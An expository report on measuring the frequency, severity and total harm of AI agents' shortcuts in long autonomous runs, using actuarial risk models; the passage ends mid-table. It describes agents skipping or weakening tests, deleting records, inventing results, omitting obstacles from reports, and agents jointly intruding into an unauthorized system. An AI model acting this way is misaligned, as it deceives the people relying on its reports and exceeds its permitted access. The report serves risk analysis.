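# How Severe Are the Shortcuts of Autonomous AI Agents? Event Frequency, Severity and Total Harm over Long Runs

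## Gaming events, severity and long autonomous runs

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a command line, a browser or a company's files, that works through a task step by step without a person approving each step. Developers now give agents programming, data work and research tasks that can run for hours, occasionally for more than a day. Nobody watches most of the steps, so users judge the work largely by signs at the end, such as whether the tests pass, the error is gone or the report has numbers in it. An agent can take shortcuts that produce those signs without doing the work. This usually does little harm, but occasionally an agent destroys data, gets into someone else's system or puts false results into a document that other people rely on. Estimating the harm requires knowing how often shortcuts happen and how much harm each one does, and both must be defined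 precisely enough to measure.

### What counts as a gaming event

A gaming event is one occasion when an agent appears to succeed by a method that the people it works for would reject, together with all the consequences.

Researchers have older names for this behaviour. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) follows Krakovna and colleagues in defining *specification gaming* as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Reward hacking* usually refers to a model learning, during training, to collect reward through flaws in the reward function. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes this from a trained model exploiting flaws in a task that a user sets. Gaming events happen in use, not in training. The term is slightly broader than specification gaming because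 it also covers actions such as deleting records to clear an error, which don't exploit a flaw in the task's wording.

An honest mistake doesn't meet the second half of the definition. Suppose an agent writes a fix, runs the tests, and ships code with a bug that the tests miss. The work looks finished and isn't, but users accept writing a fix and running the tests as a way of working, even when it lets a bug through, whereas they don't accept changing a test until it passes. This half of the definition depends on the kind of step the agent took, so applying it doesn't require knowing what the agent intended.

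Misuse by a person does not count either. If a user tells an agent to fabricate sales figures for investors, the agent follows a route its user approves, so the harm should be counted separately. OpenAI makes the same distinction in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for its GPT-6.2 models. The card separates "deliberate misuse by malicious actors" from "unauthorized actions by models during otherwise legitimate work", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

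Four examples show where the definition holds and where it strains.

If an agent repairing a payment module marks the one failing test as "skip", the test suite shows no failures, and the agent reports the job done, this is a gaming event. The same edit doesn't count if the agent states in its summary that it skipped the test because an outside service was down, since the edit then doesn't make the job look successful. The disclosure has to be somewhere a reader would actually see it, not deep in a log.

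A weakened check is harder to classify. Suppose a script compares two totals and stops when they differ by more than 0.1%, and the agent raises the limit to 5%. Sometimes the old limit really was wrong and a competent engineer would have raised it too. Whether the change counts as gaming depends on whether the agent had a reason based on the totals themselves or only wanted to get past the failure, and often the only evidence is the agent's written reasoning. Careful reviewers can disagree, so any count that includes weakened checks has some error.

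Deleting data to get past an error looks like a clearer case of gaming. For example, a migration (moving records from one database to another) might stop because 3,000 records break a rule of the new database. The agent deletes them, the migration finishes, and the agent reports success. Another agent might delete the same 3,000 records by mistyping a path while clearing out temporary files. The loss is identical, but this is a mistake, because users do accept clearing out temporary files. The deletion at the software company PocketOS is a similar, real case.

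The last example is invented results. A user asks for a comparison of five settings; the agent runs three, runs out of time, and fills the other two rows with plausible numbers. Few people would hesitate to call this gaming. Omitting a known obstacle is milder. In OpenAI's tests, as thezvi quotes them, the GPT-6.2 models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. An omission counts as a gaming event when knowing about the obstacle would have changed the reader's belief that the work was finished.

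The definition requires that the agent gain the appearance of success, so it excludes failed attempts, some of which do damage. For example, an agent that deletes a table and still can't get the program to run has lost the data without appearing to succeed. Measuring all the harm an agent does requires adding these cases, along with mistakes and misuse.

### Severity, and three things that resemble it

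Severity, written X, is the loss one event causes, in a stated unit such as money or hours of repair. It includes the work of finding out what happened and fixing it, and losses to outsiders as well as to the agent's user.

People often use the word for something else. *Potential loss* is what the event could have cost had luck gone the other way. *Overreach* is how far the agent went beyond its instructions, and *deception* is how much it did to avoid discovery; METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, scores incidents on these two, according to the oversight that catching or stopping the agent would have taken. All of these are reasonable things to care about. They don't agree with one another, as a week of invented events at one invented firm shows (1 marks the highest rank):

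| Event | Loss, hours | Potential loss, hours | Overreach, rank | Deception, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped test: the agent uses another team's password to change a shared setting, and labels the test "unreliable" | 1 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Weakened check on outgoing payments: the edit sits in the list of changes, and an engineer happens to see it within the hour | 2 | 4,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Deleted records: the command stands in plain view in the log, and a backup restores most of the data | 120 | 300 | 2 | 4 |
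| Invented results: a colleague builds on them for four days | 30 | 600 | 4 | 1 |

The top-ranked event is different in each column. A firm that sorted its incidents by overreach would first discuss a skipped test that wasted one hour.

Only loss can be totaled, because hours can be added together and ranks of deception can't. But actual loss depends partly on luck. The payment check cost only two hours because an engineer looked, so a record of losses counts it as minor. Over a long enough record the luck evens out, since the weeks in which nobody looks show up as large losses. Large losses are rare, however, so a short record will probably lack the events that matter most. Potential loss then gives some idea of what is missing, but it is weaker evidence because somebody has to decide which piece of luck to reverse. The 4,000 in the table, for example, depends entirely on how long the payment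 error is assumed to have run, which could be a day or a quarter.

Some losses also appear late. OpenAI's system card describes a model that alters test results or gives researchers misleading accounts of experiments. This may "cause no immediate harm" but still compromise the safety measures of later models. Any estimate of such an event's severity is provisional until its consequences have played out. Severity depends heavily on the detection delay, the time between the event and its discovery.

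### One shortcut, one event

One shortcut and all its consequences before discovery count as one event. If the agent deletes the 3,000 records, the billing program then sends wrong invoices, and the support staff spend a week on complaints, that is one event with a large X. The hours spent on repair after discovery also belong to the event, because the damage being repaired came before discovery. If the agent does the same thing again after someone has noticed the shortcut, that is a second event.

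The rule for counting events matters because it affects nearly every measure except total harm. If a chain of consequences that does 100 hours of harm is counted as one event, it looks rare and severe, and the worst event accounts for all of the harm. If the same chain is split into ten events of 10 hours each, it looks frequent and moderate, and the worst event accounts for a tenth of the harm.

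A second shortcut in the same piece of work is best counted as a separate event only if it would have happened without the first. Deleting records and then editing the log to hide the deletion counts as one event, while skipping a test on Monday and another on Thursday because of an unrelated failure counts as two. A single setting that makes the system ignore every failing test is one shortcut, however many tests it affects.

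The rule is harder to apply when agents act together. If a hundred agents on separate tasks each skip a test, that counts as a hundred events, even though copies of one model may share the habit. If one agent finds a way into a system it isn't authorized to access and passes the method to others, who use it, that counts as one event, and its severity includes what all of them did. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, by OpenAI agents working together is an example of the second case. Counting each participant there would turn one intrusion into hundreds and badly distort both frequency and severity. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of the messages between agents. Where those are missing, copying and independent discovery look the same, so it makes sense to publish the count both ways.

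### Runs, exposure and the event rate

A run is one continuous stretch of autonomous work, from instruction to hand-back. Exposure is the amount of agent activity in which we count events, measured in hours, actions or runs. The event rate λ is the expected number of gaming events per unit of exposure. Three events in 1,500 agent-hours give an estimate of λ = 0.002 per hour. If the rate stays constant throughout a 30-hour run, the expected number of events in that run is 30 × 0.002 = 0.06.

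Most published figures are per run, and they vary widely with the task. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a paper on agents that cheat in hacking exercises, reports that METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on its general task suite and in over 30% on a set of research engineering tasks. It also cites a Palisade Research test in which OpenAI's o3 model, when losing at chess, hacked the game environment in 88% of runs. In a benchmark of 13 models that the paper cites, exploit rates ranged from 0% for the newest Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and tightening the environment cut exploits by 87.7%. The rate λ therefore depends on the agent, the kind of task and the working environment together, so a single rate for a model is close to meaningless.

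These figures also give only the share of runs with some cheating, and one run can contain several events. Calculating a rate per hour would require the number of events and the length of the runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The 0% is an estimate too. As a rule of thumb, if n independent runs produce no events, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 3% for 100 runs. OpenAI's percentages also don't measure loss.

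### How long agents now work alone

The best-known figure is METR's "time horizon" for leading models, which is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly says that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. At five times human speed, an agent would spend eight hours on a task that takes a human expert 40.

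METR's older task suite gave unreliable readings above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's newest update, published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times behind the new suite are mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that the doubling time is steady but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 17 and 92 hours.

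Agents do less well on ordinary work than on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents worked without help to complete 46% of the company's own research tasks that take humans two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data of this kind but requires 80% success instead of 50%. It estimates that agents reach that rate on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the models' favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The adjustment is debatable, but the direction of the gap isn't in much doubt. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse on METR's new tasks when success was hard to check automatically, and that METR's staff judged none of the model-designed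 evaluations useful. Gaming is a worry on such tasks because an agent can more easily appear to succeed when nobody can easily check.

Sources report clock time less often. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* repeats Anthropic's claim that by late 2025 its model Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours, in which it built a Slack-like chat application. The claim comes from the developer and describes a showpiece. In OpenAI's simulations of everyday computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes a task. Runs of a day or more are therefore possible but probably still unusual.

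Exposure has grown faster than any of this suggests, because people run many agents at once. A Russian press account of OpenAI's figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays (about 46 hours) per researcher per day, up from 0.5. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. At the invented rate of 0.002 events per hour, a hundred such researchers would see about nine gaming events a day, even if none of the runs were long.

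A thousand one-hour runs and one thousand-hour run have the same total exposure, so at the same event rate λ they have the same expected number of events. But a person sees the work less often during the single long run, so a false result or a missing table can affect more of the agent's later work before anyone notices. Long runs may therefore make events more severe even if the event rate stays the same.

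Total harm, S, is the sum of the severities of all gaming events in a run. The event rate and the exposure determine how likely a run is to contain at least one event. Expected harm also depends on the average severity. The share of expected harm that comes from the few worst events depends on the whole distribution of severities, including losses so rare that no one may have recorded one yet.

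## The chance of at least one event and the expected harm of a run

Insurers use the collective risk model to estimate the total of an unknown number of losses of unknown size, and it applies almost unchanged to an agent's run. A motor insurer doesn't know in January how many accidents its customers will have that year or what each one will cost. Similarly, someone who gives an agent a week of work doesn't know how many gaming events will occur or how much harm each will do. In the actuarial textbook *Loss Models*, Klugman, Panjer and Willmot (2012) model the number of losses and the size of a single loss separately, then combine the two. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) addresses the data this would need for agents by mapping an agent's observable behaviour and the setting it works in to the loss quantities that insurance contracts require.

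### The compound model

Suppose a run of length T contains N gaming events with severities X₁, X₂ and so on. Total harm is

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N,

and S is zero when N is zero. The simplest version of the model assumes that events happen at a constant rate λ, that one event makes the next neither more nor less likely, and that the size of an event has nothing to do with how many there are. All of this is doubtful for AI agents, but it helps to have the formulas before dropping any of the assumptions.

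With a constant rate and independent events, N has a Poisson distribution. Cut the run into n short slices, each with the same small chance λT/n of containing an event. The chance that every slice is empty is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λT) as the slices get shorter. The chance of at least one event is therefore

P(N ≥ 1) = 1 − exp(−λT).

An agent that averages 0.5 gaming events a day and works for seven days has λT = 3.5, so the chance of at least one event is 1 − exp(−3.5), or 97%. A second week raises it only to 99.9%. Because the chance can't exceed 1, it hardly changes as a long run gets longer.

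Expected harm has no such ceiling. A run with exactly n events costs n × E[X] on average, where E[X] is the average severity. Averaging over the possible values of n, whose mean is λT, gives

E[S] = λT · E[X].

Doubling the run doubles the expected harm. The variance, which measures how widely total harm varies from run to run, has two sources. Severities differ from event to event, which contributes λT · Var(X). The number of events also differs from run to run, which contributes λT · E[X]², because a Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean. The two add up to

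Var(S) = λT · E[X²].

*Aggregate Loss Models*, a textbook chapter, gives the full derivation. The last formula squares the losses, so an event with 100 times the loss of another counts 100 times as much in the mean but 10,000 times as much in the variance.

### One agent, three sizes of event

Suppose that 90% of this agent's events cause 1 unit of harm, 9.9% cause 100 and 0.1% cause 100,000. If a unit is an hour of repair, an event in the last group would take one person about fifty years of full-time work. The average severity is 0.9 + 9.9 + 100 = 110.8 units, so the expected harm in a week is 3.5 × 110.8, or about 388 units.

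Sorting Poisson events by size produces separate Poisson counts that are independent of one another, a property that *M2 Collective Risk Modelling*, a set of lecture notes, calls thinning. So each size of event has its own small calculation:

| Cost of event | Expected events per week | Chance of at least one in a week | Contribution to expected harm | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
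| 1 | 3.15 | 96% | 3.15 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0.35 | 29% | 34.65 | 8.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.0035 | 0.35% | 350 | 90.3% |

Nine tenths of the expected harm comes from severe events, which occur in about one week in 286. The median week has 4 units of harm, and only about four weeks in a thousand exceed the average of 388. A team that used this agent for a year would have an 83% chance of seeing no severe events. In that case, the average weekly harm in its records would probably be around 38 units, a tenth of the true average, even if the team recorded every event correctly.

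The standard deviation of a week's harm is about 5,900 units, fifteen times the mean. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would give 47% of weeks negative harm, which is impossible. *aggregate loss guided tutorials*, a set of exercises for actuarial students, explains that when losses are few, their total is skewed towards high values, so a skewed distribution suits it better than a normal one.

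Eliminating every event with a harm of 1 unit would cut the chance of any gaming in a week from 97% to 30%, but would lower expected harm only from 388 to 385. Halving the number of severe events instead would leave the chance of any gaming at 97% and lower expected harm to 213. A team that tracks only the share of runs with some gaming would see a large improvement from the first change and miss the much larger reduction in harm from the second.

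Longer exposure pulls the measures further apart:

| Exposure, days | Chance of any event | Median harm | Expected harm | Chance of a severe event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 0 | 55 | 0.05% |
| 7 | 97% | 4 | 388 | 0.35% |
| 30 | over 99.99% | 117 | 1,662 | 1.5% |
| 365 | over 99.99% | about 2,060 | 20,221 | 17% |

The bottom row could equally describe a year of weekly runs.

Pooling many trials raises the chance of seeing at least one event, as lengthening a run does. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take agents many hours, audited 20 tasks for reward hacking. Fifteen tasks had at least one trial with a hacking attempt, and 10 had at least one trial that reached the audit's "exploit" level, though no exploit earned any reward. The paper reports its rate per trial because the count of tasks with at least one attempt mostly grows with the number of trials.

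### Which of two agents is riskier

Agent A takes a shortcut twice a day on average, and each event does 1 unit of harm. Agent B takes one every hundred days on average, and each event does 10,000 units of harm. Over a week, A is almost certain to have at least one event, while B has a 6.8% chance of one. A's expected harm is 14 units and B's is 700. A would have the higher expected harm only if each of B's events did less than 200 units of harm.

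Comparing expected harm is better than comparing the chance of an event, but it too leaves out how much the harm varies from week to week. An agent with 100 events a day at 1 unit each also has an expected weekly harm of 700. Its harm is between 620 and 780 in nearly every week, so its owner can plan for it. B causes either no harm in a week or at least 10,000 units.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected on these grounds to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" and preferred "probability and consequence". They define risk by three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? They list each scenario in a table with its probability and damage, and the whole table is the risk. Adding up the probabilities from the worst scenario downwards gives a *risk curve*, which shows the chance of at least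 a given amount of damage. For the agent with three sizes of event, the chance that a week's harm reaches at least 1 unit is 97%. The chance is 30% for 100 units, 5% for 200 units and 0.35% for 100,000 units.

The curve's height at its left-hand end is the chance of at least one event. The severity cap, the largest loss one event can cause, limits how far right each event can extend the curve. The area under the curve is the expected harm, and most of that area here is a strip only 0.35% high that extends to 100,000.

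Kaplan and Garrick also answered critics who said that no list of scenarios is ever complete. They added an "other" category and estimated its probability as they did for the listed scenarios, partly from the fact that no such event had happened yet. This evidence is weak for rare severe events. By the 3/n rule of thumb, it would take about 860 weeks without a severe event to show that such events happen in fewer than 0.35% of weeks.

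Banks wanted one number from the far end of the curve, and two are in common use. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe *value at risk* as the smallest loss in a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss across those same cases. Both need a time period, here a week:

| Measure over one week | Agent A | Agent B | Worse agent |
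|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one event | over 99.99% | 6.8% | A |
| Expected harm | 14 | 700 | B |
| Value at risk, worst 10% of weeks | 19 | 0 | A |
| Value at risk, worst 5% of weeks | 20 | 10,000 | B |
| Expected shortfall, worst 10% of weeks | 21 | 7,000 | B |

The value-at-risk ranking changes between 10% and 5% because 6.8% of B's weeks are bad. At 10% the threshold falls just outside those weeks, so B looks harmless. Acerbi and Tasche object that value at risk does not measure how bad losses are beyond the threshold. In the example with three sizes of event, value at risk for the worst 1% of weeks is 207 units and expected shortfall is about 35,000. If severe events did ten times as much harm, value at risk would stay at 207, while expected shortfall would rise to about 350,000.

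Value at risk for a group of agents can also exceed the sum of its members' values at risk. One copy of B has a value at risk of 0 for the worst 10% of weeks. Two independent copies have a 13% chance of at least one event, so their joint value at risk is 10,000. A firm that approved agents separately because each one's value at risk was zero could build up a large exposure. Expected shortfall avoids this problem because the figure for a group is at most the sum of the figures for its members.

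Expected shortfall at 10% is the average loss over exactly the worst tenth of weeks. For B, that tenth is made up of the 6.8% of weeks with losses and another 3.2% without, and the average is 7,000. Averaging every week whose loss is at or above the value at risk can give the wrong answer when losses come in lumps. B's value at risk at 10% is zero, so that method includes every week and gives 700. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* covers this problem in general. A harder problem is that expected shortfall depends on the part of the distribution with the fewest observations. With a year of data, for example, the worst 1% of the 52 weeks is only about half a week.

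### When the rate isn't constant

If the rate changes on a known schedule during a run, the formulas still hold with λT replaced by the rate added up over the run. Errors come from measuring the rate in short runs and extending it to long ones. If the rate starts at 0.5 events a day and rises steadily by 0.1 each day, a week has 5.95 expected events instead of 3.5. The chance of at least one event rises only from 97% to 99.7%, but expected harm rises from 388 to 659. If the rate falls during a run, the same extrapolation overstates the harm.

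Most of the evidence on whether the rate rises or falls during a run concerns agents failing at tasks, not gaming them. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that METR's data fit reasonably well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Under that assumption, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord withdrew the idea in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve and found that, for every AI model, the rate of failure fell as the task went on.

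Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such curves can't establish whether the failure rate rises or falls during a run. If some tasks are harder than others, each with its own constant rate, the agent tends to fail the hard ones early, and the combined curve looks as if the rate is falling. Repeated runs of the same task help, since large differences in difficulty make two runs more likely to have the same outcome. Zhao found that these data did not establish a falling rate for any model. They suggested a rising rate for the five strongest models in METR's older data release, but only under assumptions that can't be tested with the data. In the newer release, no strong model showed a clear rise once Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that failure accelerates over successive steps, and recommends planning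 for shorter tasks than a constant rate would allow. A rising failure rate seems somewhat more likely than a falling one, but the evidence is weak.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested reward hacking directly by giving agents chains of linked steps and measuring how often they exploited the grading. Rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, and levelled off or dipped slightly at six and seven. The paper's explanation is that agents can check their own work in the first four steps, but the fifth and sixth depend on data or calculations that only the grader has. If this is right, the rate depends on the kind of step the agent has reached, so hours are a poor unit of exposure. Extending the rate from four-step chains to longer ones would underestimate reward hacking, while extending the jump between four and five steps would overestimate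 it.

The rate can also vary between users. Suppose half the firms using an agent average 0.1 events a day and the other half average 0.9. The average rate is still 0.5 and the average expected harm is still 388, but only 75% of weekly runs contain an event, compared with 97% when every firm has the same rate. Spreading the rate around a fixed average always lowers this share, because many of the extra events at the higher-rate firms occur in runs that already had one.

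This makes it risky to estimate expected harm from the share of runs with some gaming, which is how most published figures are reported. An analyst who sees 75% and assumes a single constant rate gets about 0.2 events a day and an expected harm of 154 instead of 388. *M2 Collective Risk Modelling* notes that when many runs share an unknown rate, for example because they all use the same new model, collecting more runs reduces the effect of chance on the total but not the uncertainty about the shared rate.

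### When events come together

Shortcuts that count as separate events can have a common cause, such as a broken test server that leads an agent to skip five unrelated checks in an afternoon. If gaming events always came in groups of five, with the same average number per week, the chance of at least one would fall from 97% to 50%. Expected harm wouldn't change, because the expected harms of individual events add up even when the events are related. The chance of a severe week would barely change either, as long as the severities of the five events were unrelated.

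Shared causes matter much more across many agents. If 100 firms each run a copy of agent B and the events are independent, the expected total is seven events and a loss of 70,000 units a week. The loss would exceed 200,000 in far fewer than one week in 10,000. If instead a flaw in the shared model triggers the event at every firm at once, the expected loss is still 70,000, but most weeks have no loss and about 7% have a loss of 1,000,000 or more. An insurer with only enough reserves for the independent case would probably go bankrupt within months.

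*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, argues that such single points of failure create "textbook conditions for heavy-tailed loss distributions", in which extreme losses are far more common than under a bell curve. Agents can also pick up shortcuts from one another, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies this experimentally. In an inspection of 400 submissions that its rule had labelled as hacks, all 400 were hacks. This supports the labels but does not show how readily a shortcut would spread among agents working in a company.

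### When frequency and severity move together

*Aggregate Loss Models* gives reasons an insurer might treat the number and size of claims separately. Looser rules about whom to insure may bring more claims without making each one larger, while inflation makes claims larger without bringing more of them. With agents, the number of shortcuts and the harm each one does could easily rise and fall together. An agent on a difficult job with wide access to a company's systems may have more reason to take shortcuts and be able to do more damage with them.

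Suppose half of an agent's runs are routine, with 0.1 events a day averaging 20 units of harm each, and half are delicate, with 0.9 events a day averaging 200. Multiplying the average rate, 0.5, by the average severity, 110, gives an expected weekly harm of 385. The true figure is 637, because events are more frequent in the runs where they do more harm. If the two rates are swapped, so that the agent takes shortcuts mostly in routine runs, the true figure is 133.

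The error arises when someone combines a rate from one benchmark with a typical loss from another source. It disappears if the severities come from the same runs as the rate and every event counts equally, because events in the delicate runs then get their proper weight. For agents the error is hard to avoid at present, because experiments tend to measure how often agents cheat, while incident reports tend to describe the harm from a single case.

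*SpecBench* (2026) suggests that frequency and severity can't be treated separately on larger jobs. It scores coding agents on a "reward hacking gap" in percentage points, and both the average gap and the 90th percentile grew with the size of the program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The gap doesn't measure lost money or hours, and a run that games half of its tests may do no lasting harm. But if losses follow the same pattern, severities measured on small tasks will underestimate severity in long runs, and expected harm will grow faster than linearly with T.

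## When a few severe events make up most of the total

For the agent with three sizes of event, 90% of the expected harm comes from one event in a thousand. Severe events can supply most of the expected harm without the largest single event making up most of the harm that actually occurs, and without the average being unstable or infinite. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence, but people often call such a pattern a heavy tail and then assume that one disaster will outweigh all the other events together, or that past averages are useless.

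For this agent, only the claim about expected harm holds in the long run. In a century it would have about 18,200 gaming events, some 18 of them severe. Those 18 would do about nine tenths of the harm, but they are all the same size, so no single event would account for more than about 5% of the total. The average severity is finite, at 110.8 units, but hard to measure. Even a century of records would typically give an estimate about a fifth too high or too low, though more data would bring it closer to the true average.

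Agent B is the opposite case. Each of its events does 10,000 units of harm, and it has about one every hundred days, so in nearly every week with any harm, a single event makes up all of it. The largest event dominates only because events are few. All of B's events are equally bad, so no group of severe events supplies most of the expected harm. If a firm reports that one incident caused 90% of its losses last quarter, readers can infer little about the severity distribution unless the firm also gives the number of incidents.

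### What makes a tail heavy

The tail of a severity distribution covers large losses. P(X > x), the probability that one event causes a loss greater than x hours, describes how quickly the tail thins out as x grows. In an exponential distribution with average m, P(X > x) = exp(−x/m), so each additional m hours of loss divides the probability by about 2.7.

Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, define a heavy-tailed distribution as one with a heavier tail than any exponential distribution. In symbols, for every s > 0, exp(sx) · P(X > x) has no upper bound as x grows. They warn that people sometimes also use the term for one particular distribution or for any distribution with infinite variance.

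Work on losses commonly uses two heavy-tailed distributions, the lognormal and the Pareto. The logarithm of a lognormal loss follows a bell curve. The probability that a Pareto loss exceeds x falls as a power of x. If the smallest loss is 1, then P(X > x) = x^(−α) for every x above 1. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Multiplying x by ten makes the probability 10^α times smaller, whatever the starting value of x.

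The table compares an exponential, a lognormal with a median of 1 hour, and a Pareto with α = 1.5. All three have an average loss of 3 hours.

| Loss above, hours | Exponential | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 28 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 32 |
| 100 | 1 in 300 trillion | 1 in 1,060 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | practically never | 1 in 630,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10,000 | practically never | 1 in 3.9 billion | 1 in 1 million |

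At 10 hours the Pareto distribution looks the safest of the three. At 100 hours it is almost level with the lognormal, and at 10,000 hours it makes a loss about 3,900 times more likely than the lognormal does. A firm whose records stop at 100 hours would find it very hard to tell these two apart, though they imply very different chances of a disaster.

A small share of events can cause most of the harm without a heavy tail, even when losses have no upper limit. Suppose 99% of events have exponential losses averaging 1 hour, and 1% have exponential losses averaging 1,000 hours. The severe 1% cause 91% of the expected harm. The distribution is still light-tailed, because a loss above any given size is no more likely than under a single exponential with an average of 1,000 hours. In 10,000 events, the largest loss would average about 5,200 hours, or 5% of an expected total of about 110,000 hours.

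### How one loss produces a very large total

Take two independent losses from the same distribution. The distribution is *subexponential* if, as x grows, the chance that their sum exceeds x approaches twice the chance that a single loss does. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013), in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, show that the same then holds for any fixed number n of losses:

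P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) ≈ n · P(X > x) for large x.

For any losses without an upper limit, n · P(X > x) is roughly the lowest the chance that the total exceeds x can be. The total exceeds x whenever one loss does, and the chance that at least one of n losses exceeds x is 1 − (1 − P(X > x))ⁿ, which is close to n · P(X > x) when P(X > x) is small. With subexponential losses, n · P(X > x) is also roughly the highest the chance can be, because the chance that several medium losses add up to x becomes negligible in comparison. So when the total is extremely large, one loss almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it, which is called the *principle of a single big jump*.

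Foss and colleagues illustrate this with two losses from a Weibull distribution, whose tail is exp(−x^k). For a fixed total, the likely split between the two losses depends on k. With k = 2, a light tail, each loss tends to be about half the total. With k = 1, the exponential, every split is equally likely. With k = 1/2, a heavy tail, one loss tends to make up nearly the whole total, increasingly so as the total grows.

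The difference follows from the tail formula. Suppose the total must reach 100. For k = 1/2, the chance that a given loss exceeds 100 is 1 in 22,000, while the chance that two given losses both exceed 50 is 1 in 1.4 million. For k = 1 the two chances are equal, and for k = 2 two losses above 50 are far more likely than one above 100.

Every subexponential distribution is heavy-tailed, and Foss and colleagues describe the heavy-tailed distributions that are not subexponential as "distinctly pathological". The lognormal and Pareto distributions are both subexponential.

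How large x must be for the formula to be accurate depends on the number of events. For 100 events from the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the expected total is 300 hours, and the formula gives a 0.32% chance that the total exceeds 1,000 hours. But the other 99 events usually add nearly 300 hours, so a single loss of about 700 hours is enough, and the chance is about 0.54%. For a total above 10,000 hours, the two calculations give 0.0100% and 0.0105%, so the correction hardly matters. In *The principle of a single big jump*, Foss, Konstantopoulos and Zachary (2005) base their proofs for random walks on the same idea, that the walk follows its average path except for one very large jump.

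The principle applies only to extreme totals. Under the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the expected largest loss is about 19% of the expected total for 100 events, 9% for 1,000 events and 4% for 10,000. With α = 3 it is under 1% for 1,000 events, although that distribution is also subexponential. Whenever the average severity is finite, the largest event's share of the total shrinks towards zero as events accumulate. A team can therefore expect any catastrophic year to come from one event, but most years to have no dominant event.

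The formula also assumes that the losses are independent. Suppose a run has five gaming events, and the agent's access to the company's systems multiplies the damage from all five. If the multiplier is heavy-tailed and the rest of each loss is exponential, a catastrophic run usually has a huge multiplier. All five losses then tend to be large, and the largest averages a little under half the total. Mathematicians call such losses conditionally independent because they are independent once the shared factor is known. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) gives examples of this kind in which the principle holds and one in which it fails.

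Runs also mix different kinds of shortcut. *Convolutions of long-tailed and subexponential distributions* (Foss, Korshunov and Zachary) proves that adding lighter-tailed losses to heavy-tailed ones has a negligible effect on the chance of an extreme total. If skipped tests have exponential losses and deleted records have Pareto losses, the chance of a catastrophic run depends almost entirely on the deletions. Skipped tests can still account for most of the expected harm if there are enough of them.

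*A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) observes that the principle has no agreed definition and shows that, on one reading, it can also hold for light-tailed losses. The agent with three sizes of event follows the principle up to a point. When its weekly harm exceeds 50,000 units, a single severe event is almost always the cause. But no event causes more than 100,000 units, so a week above 150,000 needs two severe events, and the chance of that is about 6 in a million.

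### The share held by the worst events

For a Pareto distribution, the tail index alone determines how much of the expected harm comes from the worst fraction p of events. Let t be the loss that a fraction p of events exceed. Then t^(−α) = p, so t = p^(−1/α). The density of a loss of size x is αx^(−α−1), so losses above t contribute

∫ x · αx^(−α−1) dx, from t to infinity, = α/(α − 1) · t^(1−α)

to the average severity, provided that α is above 1. With t = 1 this is the whole average, α/(α − 1). Dividing the first by the second leaves t^(1−α), and putting in the value of t gives

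share of the worst fraction p = p^(1 − 1/α).

The table applies this formula to four values of α and adds three other distributions for comparison.

| Severity distribution | Worst 10% of events | Worst 1% | Worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
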